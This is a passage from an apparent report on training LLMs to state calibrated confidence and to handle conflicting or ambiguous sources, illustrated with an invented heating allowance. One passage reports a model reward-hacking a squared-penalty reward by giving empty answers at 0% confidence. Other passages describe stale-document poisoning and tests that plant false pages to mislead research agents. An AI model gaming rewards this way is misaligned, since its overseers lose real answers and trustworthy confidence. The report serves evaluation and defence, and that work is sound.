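The GPT-4 finding concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which can differ from the confidence it states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tian and colleagues in which feedback-trained models stated percentages that were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training score the model on the probability it gives to the actual text, so accurate probabilities earn the best score, while preference training lacks this property. The comparison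 covers only one family of models, and the chat format may also affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested chat-trained models only in that format.

Preference training can also reward confidence directly. It often uses a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that standard reward models give higher scores to answers that express high confidence.

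Rewarding only correctness avoids that bias but does not account for doubt. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a model gets the same reward whether it writes "55% sure" or "100% sure". It also gains nothing by declining to answer, as with the accuracy-only tests in the previous section. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful training of reasoning models used rewards of this kind.

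### How a scoring rule changes the incentive

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can supply the missing incentive. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The squared penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Under a squared-error penalty, a model that states confidence q and is right with probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero when q = p. For a model that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating 100% adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.30.

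The logarithmic rule gives a reward of ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also highest at q = p, where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero. This rule penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily. With p = 70%, the expected reward is −0.61 for stating 70% and −1.39 for stating 99%. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so developers cap the confidence just below 100%.

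If either rule is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the squared penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy.

### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* avoids the loophole by training only the model's stated confidence. The model first answers a question, and training treats that answer as fixed. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the logarithmic rule rewards or penalises only that number.

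Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They then tested the model on medical exam and common-sense questions without further training.

| Test | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63% → 63% |
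| Medical exams | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 51% → 52% |
| Common sense | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 69% → 72% |

The training almost eliminated the calibration error on trivia without changing accuracy. It did not reduce the error on common-sense questions, although confidence there became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A probe trained on the model's internal activity had a slightly lower ECE on trivia, at 0.019, but it transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.210 on the medical questions and 0.482 on the common-sense ones. Training the models themselves also improved ECE and AUROC on trivia for four others with 3 to 9 billion weights, though their ECE afterwards ranged from 0.026 to 0.148. Each training run took seven days on a single graphics processor, so a public body that runs its own open model could do it.

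### RLCR

Damani and colleagues instead train the answer and the confidence together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared penalty from the usual reward for correctness:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The derivation above gives an expected reward of p² − (q − p)². Honest confidence makes the last term zero, leaving p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average, one with a 60% chance earns 0.36, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing.

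The logarithmic rule combines less well with a reward for correctness, because it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. If a right answer earns 1 and the model states its honest confidence, the expected total is negative for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small prediction game, where the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the squared version made real predictions and got 34% right. The logarithmic version did not fail this way on ordinary factual questions, so the loophole does not always matter in practice.

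The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to recognise when evidence was missing. They also tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

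| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward alone, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose. The model still stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, so its calibration error was the share of answers it got wrong, 37%. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse.

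Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Their tests on two further models support this less strongly, because the correctness reward mostly left existing overconfidence unchanged. On the other datasets, ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo 2 7B and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3 8B with that reward. RLCR reduced it to 0.20 and 0.17, respectively.

RLCR also makes the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the analysis. A model trained only on correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when it wrote one, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. Skipping it more than halved the length of the replies.

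An ECE of 0.21 on new subjects is still high. The trained models could also assign high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For the invented heating allowance, a model might answer "28 days" with 80% confidence in one reply and "42 days" with 70% confidence in another, although at most one limit can apply.

### Where the warning appears

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence figure at the end of a reply with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning whenever a step seems unreliable. The figure comes too late to change the reasoning, but software can respond to the marker by searching for a document before the model settles on an answer.

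For the final figure, the researchers used a reward mathematically identical to that of RLCR. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five factual question sets. After training, accuracy rose from 35% to 38%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.408 to 0.119. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 90% to 3.5%.

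Some of that improvement came with too much doubt on easier questions. On trivia, the trained model was right 68% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 48%, calculated here from the published averages for right and wrong answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a harder set that requires several facts, it was right 28% of the time but stated about 44% confidence. Untrained models show the same hard-easy pattern.

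The marker had its own scale of rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The model should therefore write the marker when p is below 2/3.5, or 57%. A developer who wanted the model to flag doubt at higher values of p could increase the penalty for unmarked errors.

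Guo and colleagues trained a model to use the marker on 11,000 trivia-style questions and tested it on six factual question sets. After training, the share of wrong answers carrying a marker rose from 46% to 82%, but about a third of right answers carried one as well. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Part of that gain probably came from formatting, since the untrained model gave a clear final answer only 59% of the time and the trained one almost always did.

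Both signals helped a system decide when to search for documents. Using the final figure, it answered 41.6% of questions correctly and searched on 48% of them. Using the marker, it answered 40.9% correctly and searched on 61%. A system that always searched answered 28.4% correctly, though some of the difference may come from training that improved the answers rather than the timing of searches. The final figure is therefore more efficient for most enquiries, while the marker suits long reasoning in which an error in one doubtful step could carry into later ones.

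A model can also state its confidence before it starts reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that this early estimate needs a different training target from one given after the answer, because it concerns whether the model can solve the question at all rather than whether a particular answer is right. An office could use the early estimate to send difficult enquiries straight to staff.

### A failed experiment and its rescue

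Training by imitation is simpler than training by reward, but it depends heavily on the examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested imitation training on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers. Cacioli preregistered the experiment, recording the method and the criteria for success before the results came in.

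The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers to a question set the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then kept only the questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. After the model was trained on these examples, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rules required the project to stop.

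The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all the examples of low confidence. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could match them by writing "95%" every time. When Cacioli restored the removed questions and repeated the training, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with the confidence figures shuffled scored 0.501, which confirms that the model had learned from the figures and not just from the format.

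This fix was not preregistered and needs replication. The model also learned to report only two levels of confidence, 95% and 5%. Its 95% answers were right 77% of the time and its 5% answers 22% of the time, so the levels separated better answers from worse ones but were off by about 18 and 17 points. Relabelling them as 77% and 22% would correct the error on similar questions.

Accuracy was only 49.7% after the rescue. The loss was almost the same with and without the false answers, so they were probably not the main cause. Guo and colleagues also found that imitation reduced accuracy, from 24.5% to 21.1% in one version and 22.4% in another, while their reward-based training raised it to 27.4%. Reward-based training also lets the model practise on its own current answers, including its mistakes. An office that trains an assistant by imitation should include enquiries the assistant gets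 wrong, and check afterwards that it still answers the others correctly.

### Training the wording

The methods above compare confidence with the facts. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train for faithful expression instead. "Metacognitive" refers to a model's judgement of its own performance. The training works as follows:

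1. The model answers a question several times and attaches a confidence figure to each sentence.
2. The program compares each figure with the share of the other answers that support the sentence, and rewards close matches. Smaller rewards cover accuracy, calibration and format.
3. The model predicts what share of its figures were close. Its self-assessment score is Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².
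4. For answers with above-average faithfulness, the program multiplies that part of the training signal by 1 + Z.

If 60% of the figures in an answer were close, a model that predicted 60% gets a multiplier of 2, while one that predicted 90% gets 1.91. A separate language model then turns the predicted percentages into phrases such as "probably", adapted to the reader. An office could change the style of the phrases without repeating the training.

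Training used 2,000 questions from PopQA. The table shows average faithfulness over ten sets, including mathematics and science, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Before | Reward without self-assessment | Reward with self-assessment | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 31% → 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 55% → 57% |

Self-assessment made the largest difference on new subjects. Without it, Qwen3 scored 0.75 on PopQA but between 0.20 and 0.69 on the other nine datasets. With it, the model scored at least 0.82 on all ten. Turning the figures into words hardly changed the averages.

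A model's stated confidence can be faithful to how consistent its answers are but less accurate about whether they are correct. For Llama, the reward without self-assessment gave a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the more faithful version (lower is better). Faithfulness alone is therefore not enough for an office to choose a model.

### What developers want and what their models do

OpenAI's Model Spec counts overconfident answers as violations, but the company's models and Google's still fall short in how they word their confidence. Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models the MetaFaith instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 for faithfulness, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, all below the two small trained models. But the commercial models were much more accurate, at 69% to 78%. All three have successors that may do better.

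Every model in the training experiments had at most 9 billion weights, so these results do not prove that the new methods would work as well on commercial models. Most of the experiments also used short factual questions. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe this reliance on short questions as a general limitation of earlier work on stated confidence. They propose a reinforcement learning method for longer texts, which are closer to the replies a benefits office would send.

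Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense predict that standard training will keep harming calibration until developers treat calibration as a main measure of quality. The ConfidenceBench results suggest this prediction is too pessimistic, since Anthropic's Opus models improved with each version. But without published scores from before and after each stage of training, outsiders cannot tell which changes helped or whether the next version will keep the improvement.

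## When official sources contradict each other

A model that reports its own doubt accurately can still mislead people if it leaves out one of two conflicting pages. The bad answer about the invented allowance, for example, gave the 42-day limit but not the 28-day one. Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a quarter of unambiguous questions returned contradictory search results.

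### Three places where a conflict can arise

Two retrieved documents give different limits for the allowance. Both limits are in the text the model receives, so it has the information it needs to report the disagreement.

A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. If the limit has changed from 28 days to 42, a model trained on the old rule may disregard the new page. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in GPT-4, which got 12% of questions wrong in one test with a single passage, often because it relied on its own knowledge instead. Conversely, *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that an outdated document can overturn an answer the model gets right without documents, and that instructions to follow the documents make this worse. An office can detect both problems by asking each question with and without the page.

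A document can also contradict itself. A guide might give 28 days in its summary and 42 in its detailed rules, and software that compares whole pages can misclassify it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues inspected 50 errors made by their conflict detector, and 11 involved pages that contradicted themselves. One page reported that some experts think cats can read human emotions, then concluded that cats cannot read minds. The detector classified the whole page as evidence against the first claim.

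### The right reply depends on the cause

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that a system needs to know why its sources disagree. It should give the current answer if one source is outdated, and disregard a source that is wrong. If each answer is correct for a different place, it should combine them without presenting a dispute. If authorities really disagree, it should summarise both positions neutrally. The table applies this to the resident who was away for 35 days, using only invented evidence.

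| Cause | Evidence | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | A notice raises the limit from 28 to 42 days for absences that begin after 1 October | Ask when the absence began, or give the result for each case |
| Different jurisdictions | One page covers the north of the country and the other the south | Ask where the resident lives, or give the result for each region |
| Error | The regulation says 28 days, and the 42-day page misquotes it | Apply 28 days, cite the regulation and report the faulty page |
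| Disagreement among authorities | The ministry and the appeals board interpret the regulation differently | Give both positions, and say who decides the claim and how to appeal |

An AI system that always relies on the newest page can get the rule wrong. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) points out that a rule can replace one published later, because publication dates and effective dates differ. Old rules can also remain in force for some people. *TimelyRAG* (2026) includes such exceptions in its test questions, for example students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation rules.

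Jurisdiction matters because models are less accurate on local rules than on federal ones. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models web search and asked them about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Average accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on local ones.

### A test with a planted conflict

An office can test its assistant by adding a contradictory page to the document collection:

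1. **Choose questions the assistant already gets right.** If it answers correctly from one page and fails after the second page appears, the second page is the likely cause.
2. **Write the conflicting page.** For an outdated page, *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) requires a clearly different answer and no label such as "archived", so that the date is the only sign of age. For other causes, the page needs a matching clue, such as the region it covers.
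3. **Vary the presentation.** Two orders, three ratios of pages (1:1, 3:1 and 1:3) and three patterns of authority (both pages official, or either one a forum post) make 18 versions of each conflict. Ten conflicts then produce 180 replies. The ten conflicts matter more than the 18 versions, because replies about the same conflict tend to share the same errors.
4. **Add cases without a conflict.** *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) lists differences that should not count, such as extra detail or other wording for the same fact. The office should also ask about an absence of 20 days, for which both limits give the same result.
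5. **Score four things separately.** Staff record whether the assistant notices the conflict, reports both sides, explains the conflict, and reaches an answer that the pages justify.

The next table lists scores for five invented replies about the 35-day absence. In one version of the test, nothing shows which limit applies. In the other, the 42-day page is marked as replacing the 28-day page.

| Reply | Notices | Reports both | Explains | Justified if nothing shows which applies | Justified if the 42-day page replaces the other |
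|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You keep it. The limit is 42 days." | Not shown | No | No | No | Yes |
| "The limit is 28 days, or 42 with permission." | Not shown | No, merges them | No | No | No |
| "One page says 28 days and another says 42." | Yes | Yes | No | No, incomplete | No, incomplete |
| "The pages say 28 and 42 days, and nothing shows which applies. Ask the office." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
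| "The 42-day page replaced the 28-day one, so you keep it." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, fabricated | Yes |

The tester should count an explanation only if the pages support it. The first reply doesn't show whether the assistant missed the 28-day page or saw it and left it out, so the tester should ask in a separate conversation whether the two pages conflict.

### Silently choosing one source

Hou and colleagues found a wide gap between noticing a conflict and reporting it. Their benchmark, WikiContradict, contains 253 questions based on contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged, either within one article or between two. Human raters checked five models' replies to 48 of these questions. A fully correct reply had to give both answers, show that they conflict, and favour neither.

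Given both passages and no further instruction, GPT-4 did this for 3 of the 48 questions and Llama 3 70B for 5. When instructed to take conflicting information into account, GPT-4 did it for 5 and Llama 3 70B for 21. Most other replies gave only one answer or preferred one. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether the passages contradicted each other, it identified and explained the conflict about 88% of the time.

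Conflicts that take some reasoning to notice were harder to report. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the Lusitania, while the other gives only the number aboard and the number who died. Even with the instruction, Llama 3 70B got 18% of such questions fully right, compared with 60% when the contradiction was plain.

These models are now old, but newer ones show the same gap. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on conflicting records about a user. All five recognised conflicts more reliably than they acted on them.

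Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, looked for the cause in the internal activity of two very small models. In one with 0.8 billion weights, the activity predicted almost perfectly which of two documents the answer would follow (an AUROC of 0.99). A different, weaker signal in later layers indicated whether the model would disclose the conflict between them. An explicit instruction to disclose the conflict worked in only 35% of replies. Steering the model's internal activity made it disclose the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the instruction had failed.

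### Following repetition, position or authority

The same paragraph often appears on several pages, and models can mistake this repetition for stronger evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. When each side had one source, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts.

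Repetition reversed the models' preference for a government agency over social media accounts. When two accounts contradicted the agency in separate tables, the measured preference shifted towards the accounts by 34 points on average. The shift was 30 points when a single account's table appeared twice, but only 6 points when one table named both accounts as its sources. The models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of independent sources. If three pages of a government website copy an outdated 28-day limit, an assistant may prefer that limit to the correct one on a single page.

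Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and told it to consider credibility. Together, these steps reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Instructions alone were usually not enough. The study had models choose between fixed answers without reasoning, so repetition may have less effect on assistants that reason first.

Evidence is mixed on whether the order of documents matters. Hou and colleagues got similar results after swapping the two passages, while Schuster and colleagues had to correct for a bias toward passages in certain positions. Swapping the order takes little effort, so an office should do it anyway.

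### Blended rules and imaginary conflicts

A model can also combine two sources into a claim that neither supports. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, a television season premiered on 4 April 2017, but one web page wrongly gave its release date as 30 May. The model wrote that the season "premiered" on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, as if these were separate events. The invented reply "28 days, or 42 with permission" makes the same mistake. It is especially risky because it sounds like an ordinary rule with an exception, so a resident might waste time applying for a permission that does not exist.

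In WikiContradict, Hou and colleagues counted replies that blended the two passages as incorrect, along with replies that matched neither. Together, these made up at most 10% of any model's replies to the paired passages, and blending was not the most common error.

The opposite error is to report a conflict where none exists. When Hou and colleagues edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 classified them as consistent in only 44% of cases and reported a nonexistent contradiction in the rest. If 10 of every 100 enquiries involved a real conflict, GPT-4 would at those rates flag about 9 of the 10, but also about 50 of the other 90, so only 15% of its warnings would be correct.

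Detection has since improved. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare claims with each document separately. The model found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2% of the cases that had none. With the same 100 enquiries, about 82% of its warnings would be right. The tasks differ, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement.

### Research agents that read many pages

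A research agent searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and decides when to stop. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether one false page can mislead such an agent. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no page names it as the answer. The researchers then add a short trade review that names a different supplier.

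| Model | Right without the false page | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

GPT-5.4 found some truthful records in every task, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. Of the tasks it had solved without the false page, it adopted the false answer in 84% when the page was a trade review and 83% when it was an official audit report, but in 54% when it was an anonymous forum post.

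These results probably overstate the danger for the allowance, because both of its pages state a limit directly. The researchers also ran a test closer to the allowance case, adding a page that stated the right answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present then rose from 12% (in the single run used for comparison) to 63%, which still leaves a high error rate.

Long reports have a similar problem. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write reports from web pages that disagreed, and 51% of the claims in the reports were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims reduced this only to 50%. The measure is harsh, since even a balanced passage such as "A reports 28 days; B reports 42" can count as two contested claims.

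### Remedies with measured gains

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tried having a separate copy of the model answer from each document. Another call to the model compares the answers and writes a summary. The copies can then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. This method protects an answer that only one document supports.

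RAMDocs, a dataset used to test the MADAM-RAG method, has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. Many questions have several right answers. For example, "Michael Jordan" may mean the basketball player or a professor. Some documents are false or irrelevant. A reply counts as right only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

Cattan and colleagues tested three prompts on 458 questions with real search results. One was an ordinary prompt, one had the model first identify the type of conflict, and one supplied the type chosen by human experts. The researchers scored whether each reply handled the conflict appropriately for its type.

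The table shows these results and others. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Remedy | Test and model | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of conflict first | Cattan and colleagues, average of six set-ups | 64% → 74% |
| Supply the correct type | Cattan and colleagues, average of six set-ups | 64% → 89% |
| One copy of the model per document | RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 33% → 34% |
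| One copy of the model per document | RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 21% → 26% |
| Report detected conflicts to the model and ask again | TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% → 89% |
| Tell the agent to verify what it finds | DRNOISE, GPT-5.4 | 12% → 28% |
| Supply all the records without a search | DRNOISE, GPT-5.4 | 12% → 91% |

Running separate copies of the model takes a lot of computation for the gain on RAMDocs, since three rounds require about 20 calls per question. The method did better on questions with one right answer and subtly false documents, where it raised Llama's score from 27% to 43%.

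Asking a question again after detecting a conflict mostly helped. On such questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. But the method does not assess which sources are reliable. In an example from the same experiment, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

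The largest gains came from giving the model better information. The best model in Cattan and colleagues' test identified the type of conflict correctly only 65% of the time, which limits what it can do without help. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded well to 36% of the questions with conflicting opinions, though some of those questions were disputes over values rather than facts. When the model identified the type of conflict first, this rose to 73%, but its replies were slightly worse when there was no conflict.

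An office can supply much of the missing information by recording on each page when the rule takes effect, where it applies and which page it replaces. *Stale-Document Poisoning* found that filtering documents by date consistently reduced errors when the dates were reliable. GOV.UK Chat also filters government pages, but filtering cannot settle a conflict between two pages that are both in force.

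Staff can also look for contradictions before residents ask about them. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) used a model to find possible conflicts for people to review, and estimated that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict other information in the encyclopedia. Reviewers found substantially more contradictions with the tool than without it. For the invented allowance, such a review could lead the office to correct one of the two pages, which would also help residents who read the website without using the assistant.

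## Questions and rules with more than one reading

Correcting one of the two pages about the invented heating allowance would settle the number of days, but not what counts as a "temporary absence". Suppose both pages now give a limit of 28 days, and a resident spent 35 days away from home, 10 of them in hospital. The allowance stops if every day away counts, but continues if hospital days don't, because the absence then lasted only 25 days. The rule is ambiguous because its wording supports more than one reasonable reading, even though the sources agree word for word.

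### Unclear questions and unclear rules

A resident's question can be ambiguous too. "I was away for 35 days this winter, so do I lose the allowance?" could describe one trip or two shorter ones, which matters if the limit applies to each trip separately. The resident knows which it was, so the assistant can ask. But the resident can't settle what "temporary absence" means or whether hospital days count, because their answer would not bind the benefits office. Only an authority can settle that, such as the office itself, a tribunal or whoever writes the rule.

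Often both the question and the rule are unclear, and learning the facts can make the unclear rule irrelevant. A resident who took a single 35-day trip and spent none of it in hospital is over the limit on either reading of the rule. The assistant should therefore ask about the facts first and explain the two readings only if they lead to different results.

| Situation | Invented example | Fitting reply |
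|---|---|---|
| Every reading gives the same answer | Away for 20 days, some of them in hospital | Answer without raising the ambiguity |
| The user knows what they meant, and the answers differ | Away for 35 days, in one trip or two | Ask |
| The question has a few meanings with short answers | "When does it start?" (applications or payments) | Answer under each meaning |
| One meaning is much likelier and a mistake costs little | "When are you open?" (the office or the telephone line) | Answer under the likeliest meaning and say so |
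| The rule itself is unclear | One 35-day trip, with 10 days in hospital | Set out the readings, what follows from each, and who decides |

The threshold formula from the section on declining can be adapted to show when a question is worth asking. Let p be the chance that the assistant has understood the user correctly, L the penalty for a wrong answer, and c the cost of asking. Answering at once has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, if misunderstanding is the only source of error. Asking first scores 1 − c, if the reply clears up the meaning. Asking is therefore better when

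(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

In the earlier example, a right answer saved a resident one hour and a wrong one took six hours to correct. If a clarifying question takes six minutes of the resident's time, c is 0.1, and asking is worthwhile once the chance of a misunderstanding exceeds 0.1/7, or 1.4%. If one resident in five gives up when asked, c rises to 0.3 and the threshold to 4.3%. The formula doesn't apply to an unclear rule, because the resident can't clarify it.

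### How often models ask, and whether it helps

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when the models had to answer the questions, none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases, and they almost never declined to answer.

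The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill came from overusing the label. The test instructions were to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. The test also had no separate category for replies that gave an answer for each reading, which can be the best response. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, which has several successors.

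Retrieval made the models ask clarifying questions even less often, although adding relevant passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. This is a risk for a benefits assistant, which would normally work from retrieved pages, because a page can state the rule correctly without showing which situation the resident has in mind.

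More recent open models do ask questions in some settings, though not always useful ones. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave three models planning tasks in which a robot's plan might not match a person's goals. Mistral-Small-24B asked six questions on average, Qwen3.5-27B four and Gemma-4-26B two. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goals, and fewer than 20% of Qwen's were purely about what the person wanted. Testers should therefore check what a model asks as well as how often.

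There is less evidence on whether asking clarifying questions improves the final answer. In an experiment described in the first section, adding clarification sharply reduced a model's uncertainty when the uncertainty came from ambiguity. In Su and Cardie's test, the stronger models were roughly 10 to 15 points less accurate on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, which suggests how much clarification might improve accuracy. Neither result involves real users, who may misunderstand a clarifying question or give up. An office could measure the benefit by having staff play residents with known circumstances and comparing the assistant's accuracy with and without clarifying questions.

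Ambiguity also affects the confidence estimates described earlier. Suppose a question has three equally good answers and a model gives each a third of the time. Its semantic entropy is ln 3 = 1.10 nats, higher than the 0.90 in the earlier example, even though every answer is right. *MAQA* (2024) tested five ways of measuring uncertainty on questions with several valid answers, covering world knowledge, mathematics and common sense. Methods based on entropy and on consistency still estimated the model's own uncertainty well. This is more encouraging than the result in *Why Don't You Know?*, where stated confidence became much less useful on such questions. But a system with a fixed cut-off would still treat the 1.10 nats in the example as ignorance, so an office should include questions with several valid answers when setting the cut-off.

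### Calibration when experts disagree

Researchers normally measure calibration by comparing a model's confidence with how often its answers are right. An unclear rule that no authority has interpreted has no right answer to use in that comparison. A workable substitute is to compare the weight a model gives each reading with the share of qualified readers who choose it. For a benefit rule, these readers might be welfare lawyers, experienced caseworkers or the tribunals that decided similar cases.

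Suppose 100 benefits lawyers read the invented rule, and 55 conclude that every day away counts while 45 would leave out hospital days. The Brier score can use each lawyer's opinion in place of the outcome. If a model gives the first reading a weight of w, its average score is (w − 0.55)² + 0.2475, which is lowest when w is 0.55. The table compares three replies, with a list without weights treated as 50% for each reading. The last column shows their scores if 95 of the 100 lawyers chose the first reading.

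| Reply | Score if lawyers split 55 to 45 | Score if lawyers split 95 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "55% for the first reading" | 0.248 | 0.208 |
| "95% for the first reading" | 0.408 | 0.048 |
| Both readings, no weights | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the lawyers are almost evenly split, the model that states 95% hides a real dispute, even if a tribunal later agrees with it. The list without weights does nearly as well as the exact figure in this case. But when 95 lawyers agree, the list presents a fringe view as an equal alternative.

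A poll of 100 lawyers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it cannot show that 55% is a better weight than 50% or 60%. A tester would also need to know how experts split on many rules, including some on which nearly all of them agree, to see whether the model gives a reading more weight when more experts favor it.

The reply should also make clear what its percentage refers to. "55% of lawyers read it this way" can differ from the resident's chance of losing the money. If three of these lawyers, picked at random, decided the case by majority vote, the chance of losing would be 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 57%. If the office has told its staff to count hospital days, the first decision will almost certainly go against the resident, whatever the lawyers think.

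### Why a headcount does not settle the law

A court can have good reasons to adopt a minority reading. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) discusses the legal standard of "reasonable" care with the example of how quickly a shop should clean up a spill. A survey could show how long shops usually take, but the legal standard also depends on how long they should take, which is a value judgement.

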